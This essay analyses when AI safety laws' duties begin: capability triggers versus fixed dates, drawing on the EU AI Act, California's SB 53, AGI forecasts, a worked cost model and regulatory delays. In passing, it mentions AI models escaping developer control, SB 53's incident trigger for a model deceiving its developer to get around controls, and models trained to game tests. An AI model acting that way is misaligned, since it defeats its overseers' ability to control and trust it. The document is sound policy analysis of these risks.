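# Capability-keyed triggers and calendar-keyed deadlines in AI safety legislation

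## What an activation clause is and what it contains

An activation clause is the part of a law that fixes when a duty begins. Most statutes set a date, such as 1 January. Laws on the safety of advanced AI often work differently, because the dangers they address, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control, may arrive next year, in twenty years or not at all. So besides fixed dates, legislators have written duties that begin when an event occurs, such as the computation used for a model passing a set amount, a model showing a dangerous ability in testing, or an accident. A calendar-keyed deadline is a clause that starts or ends a duty on a fixed date, and a capability-keyed trigger is one that starts a duty when AI reaches a stated milestone.

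Most of the examples below come from two laws: the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers nearly every kind of AI, and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the developers of the most advanced models.

### Enacted, in force, applicable, enforced

People who say that a law "took effect" may mean any of four things. Enactment is the legislature's adoption of the text and, where the constitution requires it, the signature of a governor or president. Entry into force is when the text becomes part of the law. Application is when a particular duty binds the people it addresses, and enforcement begins when an authority gains the power to compel and punish them. A note from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, explains that rules in force already produce legal effects but need not be mandatory until their date of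 application.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, show how far apart these moments can be. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 1 August 2024 as the date the Act entered into force and 2 August 2025 as the date the duties began to apply. Fines start a year later because the application clause, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, excludes the article on fining providers of these models from the provisions that apply from August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, firms whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

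For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not punish them for ignoring. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during that time. It also lists the powers officials have had since 2 August 2026: to demand information or access to a model, order risk-reducing measures, have a model withdrawn, and fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Someone who asked in December 2025 whether the Act was "in effect" could truthfully have been told either yes or no. American statutes tend to combine entry into force and application in one "effective date", though penalties can still start later.

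### The parts of a clause

Take an invented clause:

> Developers of models that can do X must do Y within 90 days of a finding by Z.

An activation clause is an if-then commitment turned into law. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. In his example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, and Y is storing the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model) where a terrorist group could not get them. Z can be a national AI safety institute.

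An activation clause contains a variable and a level. The variable is what somebody observes, and the level is the value at which the duty starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group to inform the state's lawmakers, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value. The report sorts the possible quantities into facts about the developer (its head count), cost (computation), the model (its test scores) and impact (its number of users). If the variable is a model's ability to help a novice, the level has to specify how much help and how unskilled the novice is. Karnofsky's version uses a "substantial chance" that the attempt succeeds, which leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies it.

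The threshold level can also change over time. The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve.

The invented clause assigns the finding to Z but does not specify who runs the tests. The developer has the model first and knows it best, but it also has the most to lose from a positive result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when regulated firms alone determine whether a rule covers them, the rule may achieve little because so few visibly comply.

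An activation clause can have one body measure and another decide whether the duties apply. Under the AI Act, a developer counts its own training computation and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice it may argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it tells the developer.

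The 90 days are a grace period that starts when the institute publishes its finding. Suppose a model gains ability X in January, and the institute tests it in May and publishes its finding on 1 July. The duty then takes effect at the end of September. The activation lag, which is the time from when the capability first exists to when the duty takes effect, is about nine months, but the statute specifies only the last three.

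The clause has no long-stop date, on which the duty would begin even without a finding. If Z lacks the staff, access or courage to make a finding, the duty never begins. The clause also doesn't say when the duty ends. A fuller draft would add "and in any case from 1 January 2030, until Z withdraws its finding", and each addition would raise its own disputes.

### Compute, evaluations, the frontier and time horizons

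Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion of these operations, added up over a model's entire training.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For weapons advice, the ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run it responsibly, so evaluators use safer laboratory tasks or, most often, question sets. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that results can mislead in both directions. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or denied it tools, or look dangerous because it memorised similar problems.

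"Frontier model" means, roughly, one of the most capable models of its day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition but prefers one that covers any model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because its rivals have improved.

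Many forecasts of AI progress use a measure called time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long people typically need for the task. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or can replace a person for that long.

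Time horizons are an uneven scale, which matters for any statute that uses one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, for lack of capacity, its measurements may come some time after a model's release or not at all, so a duty that depended on METR's figure could be delayed indefinitely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

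### How far each signal lies from the danger

These quantities are all indirect measures of what legislators fear, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) orders them by how indirect they are. Ideally, a regulator would limit risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm taken together. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to rely on such a rule.

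Capability is a less direct measure of risk. A model that can help design a toxin does damage only if someone wants the toxin, can get access to the model and meets weak defences. Even so, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers have mostly settled on capability as their measure. Training compute is less direct still. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so it is a rough guide to capability and a rougher one to risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and would use capability to decide when a developer must add safeguards.

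The remote signals have the advantage of being available early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this timing "determination time." A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when it draws up the budget. It can get test results only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public appear only after release. This order limits what a law can require. For example, a duty to handle training data in a certain way makes little sense if the developer learns that it is covered only after training ends.

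The proxies also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the compute used in pre-training as an early regulatory metric that went wrong. Pre-training is the first stage of training and, in earlier models, was the largest. Developers have since shifted computation towards inference, the running of a finished model, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold it surveys counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

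Incidents are the triggers closest to the danger, usually because the harm has already happened. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten cases and compared them with the reporting rules of the AI Act and SB 53. They read both laws as mostly requiring harm before a report is due. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has led to harm. But the developer can see the theft, not what the thief does next.

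If a drafter defines an incident by the event rather than by its victims, the trigger can apply before the damage occurs. The World Health Organization's rules, for example, require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues find one comparable trigger in SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

### Dates and triggers in the same law

Hardly any statute relies only on a capability trigger or only on a calendar deadline. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists three ways for a model to come under the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models: an evaluation of its capabilities, a presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission to designate that particular model. None of these had effect until 2 August 2025. A developer whose model passed 10^25 FLOP that spring had no duty under the article at the time.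 The duty began on 2 August for models new to the market and two years later for models already on sale. The trigger itself also includes a two-week deadline for notification.

A capability threshold chosen by the developer can also trigger a statutory duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the AI Act and SB 53 increasingly require such frameworks, though companies have set the thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

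| Type of clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Calendar-keyed deadline | 2 December 2027, for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in Annex III |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, AI Act, Article 51(2) |
| Spending threshold | $100 million in training cost, California's vetoed SB 1047 |
| Capability threshold | "High-impact capabilities", AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) |
| Designation | Commission decision, AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) |
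| Incident trigger | "Critical safety incident", California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary if-then commitment | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

Each of these clauses rests on a forecast. Drafters who set a date are guessing when the danger will come, and those who set a compute threshold are guessing how much computation a dangerous model needs. Those who choose an incident trigger assume that the first accident will be small enough to learn from. The forecasts disagree. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times and heavy redaction of the evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own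 AI use that real work lags far behind what the popular charts project, and that the gap is growing. Supporters of triggers hold that they work better than dates when a forecast is wrong. Whether they are right depends on what happens to each kind of clause if the danger comes sooner than its drafters expected, much later, or in a form that nobody thought to measure.

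## The argument that triggers protect a law against wrong forecasts

A legislature that keys a duty to a capability doesn't have to guess when the capability will arrive. The duty begins when the capability arrives or soon after, and if it never arrives, nobody has to comply. If drafters instead set a fixed date of 2035 because they expect the danger then, and it arrives in 2028, the duty won't apply for the first seven years of the danger.

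### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of this argument is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted rules that would be ready for a sudden breakthrough, and that politicians could agree on even while disagreeing about when one might come. They wrote that the key is "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict rules would take effect if progress was fast and "relax accordingly" if it slowed.

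An ordinary capability threshold can tighten the rules when a model crosses it, but it doesn't relax them if progress then stalls, because the model is still over the threshold. The requirements "relax" only in the sense that they don't apply until a model reaches the threshold. To ease requirements that already apply, a law would have to scale the burden to the model's capability. Bengio and colleagues propose one device that does this, the safety case, in which a developer must argue with evidence that its system keeps risk within set limits. It is easier to show that a weak system is safe, so the work required rises and falls with capability.

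Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, which appeared a few months later, makes explicit the political argument that people with different forecasts can sign the same if-then commitment. Some people think that AI could soon guide a novice through building a biological weapon, so they expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon. Others think this will take decades or never happen, so they expect it to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky imagined companies trying out such commitments voluntarily, auditors and standards bodies refining them, and legislators making law from whatever had proved practical, perhaps as soon as two years later.

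Late in 2024 campaigners proposed applying the idea internationally through a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would judge what counts as too close. A developer could continue with a general-purpose model by showing a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a figure such as 0.002%, although nobody can yet calculate such a risk with anything like that precision.

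*Adaptive AI Laws*, by Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, makes the broadest version of the argument. He would have legislators pass many contingent rules now, most of them inactive at first. Besides triggers, he uses sliding scales, which raise or lower a requirement continuously, and decision trees, which prepare a different law for each outcome. For example, one branch would bring in extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, and another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grows. He expects this approach to make lawmakers think through futures they would otherwise put off considering, and to let AI companies know in advance how the law will change. He also says that legislators could amend the rules whenever technology or society changed, which would make the law somewhat less predictable for those companies.

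### What has to be true for it to work

All four proposals assume that the milestone tracks the danger, that someone can measure it in time, and that the state can act once the trigger fires.

A milestone tracks the danger better when the drafter defines it narrowly. In Karnofsky's weapons example, which is narrow, the novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the line is a chance of success above about 10%. The danger of a model over that line is easy to see, while a milestone such as "human-level AI" has a much looser connection to any particular harm. Even with narrow milestones, the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that the risks now getting attention may turn out not to be the important ones, and that if-then rules suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky's partial answer is that different dangers often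 call for the same protection. A trigger written for bioweapons would make a developer guard its model's weights, which would also help against a threat nobody had listed.

Bengio and colleagues write that tests can miss a dangerous ability, so any decision that depends on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. Karnofsky likewise recommends starting safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. Such a buffer makes a missed trigger less likely, but the duty will then sometimes start well before there is anything to guard against.

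The assumption about the state gets the least attention of the three. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate advanced models, and they say that regulators will need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them. A trigger doesn't supply either, so someone still has to fund and staff the testing body and give it access to models on an ordinary schedule, years before the milestone if possible. A law whose duties are all dormant may make this harder, because an agency with nothing to enforce has a weak case for funding.

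### How far the forecasts disagree

If forecasters agreed on a date, legislators could simply use it. They don't agree, and they are not all forecasting the same event.

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches it when the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone more than a year earlier. The median is the date he considers equally likely to be too early or too late. The group uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a later stage, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

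Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of well over a thousand people, runs *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and a stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The stricter question's criteria, which Manifold's question of the same title copies, include a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try hard to tell the system from a human.

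The most demanding definition of AGI comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The paper defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

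| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 in April 2026; the group's dates have since become slightly earlier | Earlier, from late 2029 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | June 2028, as of June 2026 | Later: Metaculus had December 2026 in late 2024 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | June 2033, as of October 2025 | Later: Metaculus had April 2030 in early 2025 |
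| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Expected impact of AI by 2040 revised upwards |

The forecasts range from 2028 to 2050 partly because they define the milestone differently, and replacing programmers is a lower bar than beating nearly all professionals at nearly everything. But the forecasters also disagree. Assuming nothing slows development, Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a median date of 2039 for *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That milestone is harder than the expert panel's, yet Sentinel's date is eleven years earlier.

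Changes in the forecasts don't settle the matter either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Metaculus forecasts have since moved later overall, while those of Kokotajlo's group have moved earlier. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported similar dates from three methods of projecting when the Automated Coder will arrive: extrapolating the time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue, and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the forecasters chose important inputs by judgment and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. They also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slowed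 it would make their dates too early.

The expert panel's dates may be too late. In the spring of 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, but METR published a result of just over three hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three benchmarks in the institute's earlier work. Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't show that the panel is wrong about when AI will outdo lawyers and accountants at their jobs. But even on the panel's own figures, the early dates are likely enough to matter to legislators. The panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes at all, which together imply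 roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

### A worked example of the costs

Whether a trigger is the better answer to this disagreement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2042, each with a probability of one third. Suppose also that each year the duty comes late does 10 units of harm to society, and each year developers carry the duty before the capability exists does 1 unit.

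The best start date for the duty is the earliest one, 2028. A duty that starts then is never late, and it is needless for zero, four or fourteen years, depending on when the capability arrives. The average is six needless years, which gives an average loss of 6. Starting in 2032 would avoid four needless years in two of the three cases, but the duty would come four years late in the other, and the average loss would rise to about 17.

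Now take a trigger that acts half a year after the capability arrives, at a cost of 5. With probability *m* it misses, and officials impose the duty only four years after the capability's arrival, at a cost of 40. Its average cost is

5(1 − *m*) + 40*m* = 5 + 35*m*.

This is below 6 only if *m* is below 1/35, or about 3%. No test of AI capabilities in use today could promise that.

If a needless year costs 5, the result reverses. Every date up to 2032, including 2028, costs 30 on average, and the trigger costs less unless it misses more than about 71% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

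| Cost of a needless year | Best fixed date | Average cost of that date | Trigger is cheaper if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2028 | 3 | (never cheaper) |
| 1 | 2028 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 2028 | 12 | 20% |
| 3 | 2028 | 18 | 37% |
| 5 | 2028 to 2032 | 30 | 71% |
| 8 | 2032 | 40 | 100% |

Whether a duty should start on a fixed date or at a capability trigger depends on how much it costs. Requiring a developer to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers wastes little money if the danger is still far off, so a legislature can set an early date for these duties. Halting a training run, or securing a model against a hostile state's hackers, is expensive enough that doing it unnecessarily for a decade would be a serious loss, and for those duties even an unreliable trigger can be better than any date.

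The three assumptions behind the argument for triggers allow a rough estimate of *m*. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the trigger works about 73% of the time and misses 27%. A needless year would then have to cost about 2.4, nearly a quarter of the cost of a late one, before the trigger became the better choice. That seems high if, as Bengio and colleagues also write in the *Science* paper, the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Someone who believes that of a particular duty has a good reason to start it on an early date rather than wait for a milestone.

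Whether a trigger does better than a fixed date also depends on the drafter's own forecast. If the three arrival dates, from earliest to latest, have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a needless year still counts as 1, the 2028 date has an expected loss of only 2.6, which no trigger with a half-year delay can match. If the probabilities are reversed, so that 2042 is the most likely, the expected loss rises to 9.6, and a trigger can miss up to 13% of the time and still do as well. So people who are confident that AGI is near have the least use for triggers, although they are often the ones who propose them.

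The model leaves out several things, including false triggers, which would start the duty too early. These do little harm when the duty is cheap. If it costs 1 a year, starting three years early does less harm than starting half a year late. If it costs 5 a year, starting three years early does three times as much harm as the half-year delay. False triggers are therefore most harmful for expensive duties, which are the ones for which triggers otherwise look best.

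The calculation also treats errors as unrelated, but a trigger is most likely to miss a capability that arrives early, when testers and regulators have had the least time to prepare. Karnofsky warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be mature enough to contain them. A year's delay may also be more harmful when progress is fast. If the loss from that delay were 20 in the 2028 case, the average loss under a trigger that never missed would still be 6.7, and the less burdensome duty would again do better with a date. A drafter who misjudges when AI will become dangerous may, for the same reasons, misjudge which capability will make it dangerous.

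Finally, the comparison assumes that the legislature would pass either law. Bengio and Karnofsky valued triggers partly because sceptics could vote for them. If a bill with a 2028 date can't win a majority, it doesn't matter that it does well on average in the comparison.

### The case for resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from the same uncertainty and reach a different conclusion. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, as insurers can for car accidents, and no precise model from which to calculate it, as poker players can from the rules of the game. Estimates often differ by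 orders of magnitude. On this view, the probabilities used in the worked example above are only opinions, so the result is too.

They recommend resilience, society's capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They would adopt many of the measures under any forecast, such as technical expertise in government, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers, and stronger defences against attacks that AI could assist. So far this is consistent with the cost model, because most of these duties cost developers little, and low-cost duties should start on a fixed date.

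In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building AGI, unlike building a nuclear bomb, would be neither unmistakable nor immediately world-changing. If a definition of AGI is based on AI's economic effects, nobody can apply it until businesses have spent years adopting the technology. If it is based on test scores, companies can train models to do well on the tests without making them useful. A system might also meet some definition of AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or be able to improve itself while being far from meeting the definition. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on the access and authority that people give it.

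This argument is convincing against any statute that begins "when AGI is achieved", because the forecasters in the first table could not have agreed on whether such a clause had been triggered. It is weaker against a narrow trigger such as Karnofsky's, which concerns one ability and one kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden effects mainly because organisations take decades to absorb a new technology. But in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they grant that an attacker does not have to wait for this. For weapons and hacking, they rely instead on defenders keeping up, as software companies eventually did against the computer worms of the early internet, after a period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

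*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make it a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay responds, stresses that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee. That is a poor reason for triggers, because nobody can write a milestone for an ability that nobody has imagined, though it may be a reason for stronger government powers. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay has risks of its own.

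A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a trigger lets legislators settle the response to a warning in advance, while there is still time to argue about it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for AI that improves itself, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course if the trajectory changes. But in their Knight Institute essay, they also describe a US government that is hobbled by decades of accumulated veto points and procedure and has so far invested little in resilience. If no response had been agreed beforehand, that same government would have to choose one after the warning came.

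Even so, a trigger can take effect too late to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. A trigger that took half a year to act, as in the worked example, would restrict the leading developer after others had released models with the same ability to the public. Protection would then depend on whether synthetic DNA companies were screening their orders and whether hospitals had patched their software.

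## Fixed dates: how they work and why they slip

Drafters can name a date, set a period that runs from the day the law passes, or give each duty its own date. A legislature can most safely set early dates for duties that place little burden on developers, such as reporting incidents.

### Three ways of writing a date

The AI Act sets its dates in three ways. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the clause that sets them, as the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication. The clause then gives a default date for applying it: "It shall apply from 2 August 2026." Some provisions are exceptions with their own dates. The bans on certain uses of AI began on 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though the related fines kept the default date.

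When a bill sets its deadline as a named day, each month of debate leaves one month less to prepare. A clock keeps the preparation time the same but moves the deadline back if the bill is slow to pass. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on advanced AI, uses clocks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. One would set the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, another would govern the licensing of independent organisations to check the largest developers, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to count.

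A start date also needs a rule for products already on sale. The AI Act gives suppliers of older general-purpose models two extra years to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains that this is meant to give them time to adapt their models. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 got the extra time, but would have got none by waiting until 3 August. High-risk systems on sale before their rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. When the EU postponed the main high-risk rules by sixteen months, it also extended this exemption to systems that go on sale during those months.

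The three American state laws on frontier developers have simpler clauses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, starting in 2028. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits.

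Dunne thinks the three laws were intentionally coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks. The most demanding duty, the audit, has the latest date.

### What a date makes possible

A fixed date lets people prepare for audits before any model is dangerous enough to need one. The Illinois law requires developers to buy audits starting in 2028, so someone thinking of setting up an AI audit firm knows there will be clients and can hire and train staff in 2027. Developers can budget for the fee, and a state agency can recruit people who know how to read the reports.

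The AI Act's drafters planned for this kind of preparation. The European Commission's *Recital 179* page gives their reasons for the dates. The rules on supervisory and certification bodies had to apply from August 2025 so that those bodies would be working before the general start a year later. Mishcon de Reya reprints more of the recital, which sets 2 May 2025 as the target for codes of practice. That would have given developers of general-purpose models three months with an agreed way of showing compliance before their duties began.

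The final code came out in July, about three weeks before the duties began on 2 August, and Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) was still reporting it as news on 1 August. The law did not make the duties wait for the code, but the year without fines made the code's lateness easier to manage. For high-risk systems, the EU moved the date itself because technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, acknowledges that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A fixed date can therefore encourage standards bodies and governments to prepare on time, but it can't ensure that they do.

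Three months' notice was enough for SB 53 because developers can meet its main requirements on their own. A company can write and publish its own safety framework without waiting for a standard or a licensed auditor. An audit law depends on a profession that barely exists, so a short deadline would mostly produce bad audits.

### Colorado's three start dates

No American AI law has had more trouble with its start date than Colorado's AI Act, which concerns AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, rather than catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). It was to take effect in February 2026, which left about twenty months to prepare.

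Opponents and uneasy supporters of the Colorado law also used those months. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that August legislators settled for postponing its start to 30 June 2026. In December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne, in an essay for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, credits the order with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Colorado law in court, and the US Department of Justice joined the suit. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement, according to Enterprise DNA, a commercial website.

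On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 Act and replaces it with a lighter law that starts on 1 January 2027. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says it replaces the framework "in its entirety". The 2024 Act, which companies had spent two years preparing for, will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

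Colorado's new law drops impact assessments and risk-management programmes, the old law's main burdens. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* also shows that the state must now write detailed rules, which the old law left optional. How much companies know about their duties on 1 January will depend on how quickly officials write those rules.

The same governor signed both laws, so a change of government does not explain the reversal. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support for the second. Critics objected to the first law's content, and they might have succeeded whatever the date. But a long wait before a duty begins gives opponents time to organise before anyone benefits from it. SB 53 was already in force by the time critics could have organised a similar campaign against it.

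Postponement can also last much longer. The REAL ID Act of 2005 told federal agencies to refuse identity cards that did not meet a national standard. They began doing so on 7 May 2025. Sylvester (2024) puts that date 17 years after the initial compliance deadline. A higher legislature can cancel a date altogether. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new audit, transparency or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 315 among the laws the ban targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

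### How often agencies miss their deadlines

Many duties can't begin in practice until an agency has written rules or licensed somebody, so the agency's own deadline matters as much as the developer's. The standard study, *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), used new data on the actions of US federal agencies to examine how often Congress sets deadlines, for whom, and with what effect. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Agencies finished actions an average of 386 days after the deadline, and significant actions an average of 508 days after it. These figures come from *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), which gives standard errors of 17 and 49 days for the two averages. If anything, the averages understate the delays, because they leave out rules that were never finished.

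Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines made agencies faster, but they call the effect modest. Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important actions, which probably take longer anyway, so simply comparing actions with and without deadlines may understate the benefit. They also found that agencies under a deadline more often used interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented.

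Other counts look no better.

| Deadlines counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies, 1995 to 2014 | More than 1,400 missed, over half of the total |
| Environmental Protection Agency, actions under the Clean Air Act, as of 2005 | 256 of 338 missed (76%) |
| 159 federal regulations with deadlines in 2011 | 78% of required actions late |
| Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, more than 400 rules due within a year | 224 written by May 2023, not all of them final |

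The first count comes from the R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*, which also cites the third count, by the campaign group Public Citizen. The other two come from Wu.

Some deadlines are impossible to meet. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos 2023) describes how Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to rule on a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Energy Department, the applicant, had about $25 million left for a licensing process it expected to cost $14 million a month. Other delays are partly a choice. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which examined rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treats lateness as a management problem in which officials weigh political feasibility against their capacity.

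If the FRONTIER Act passed and its rules ran late by the average for significant actions, they would take 688 days, or nearly two years, instead of 180. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, but none could be licensed until the licensing rules existed. None of the evidence concerns AI, and a well-funded office might do better. But an office that must hire its first staff while writing rules for a new industry looks more like the agencies under Dodd-Frank than like an established regulator making a routine update.

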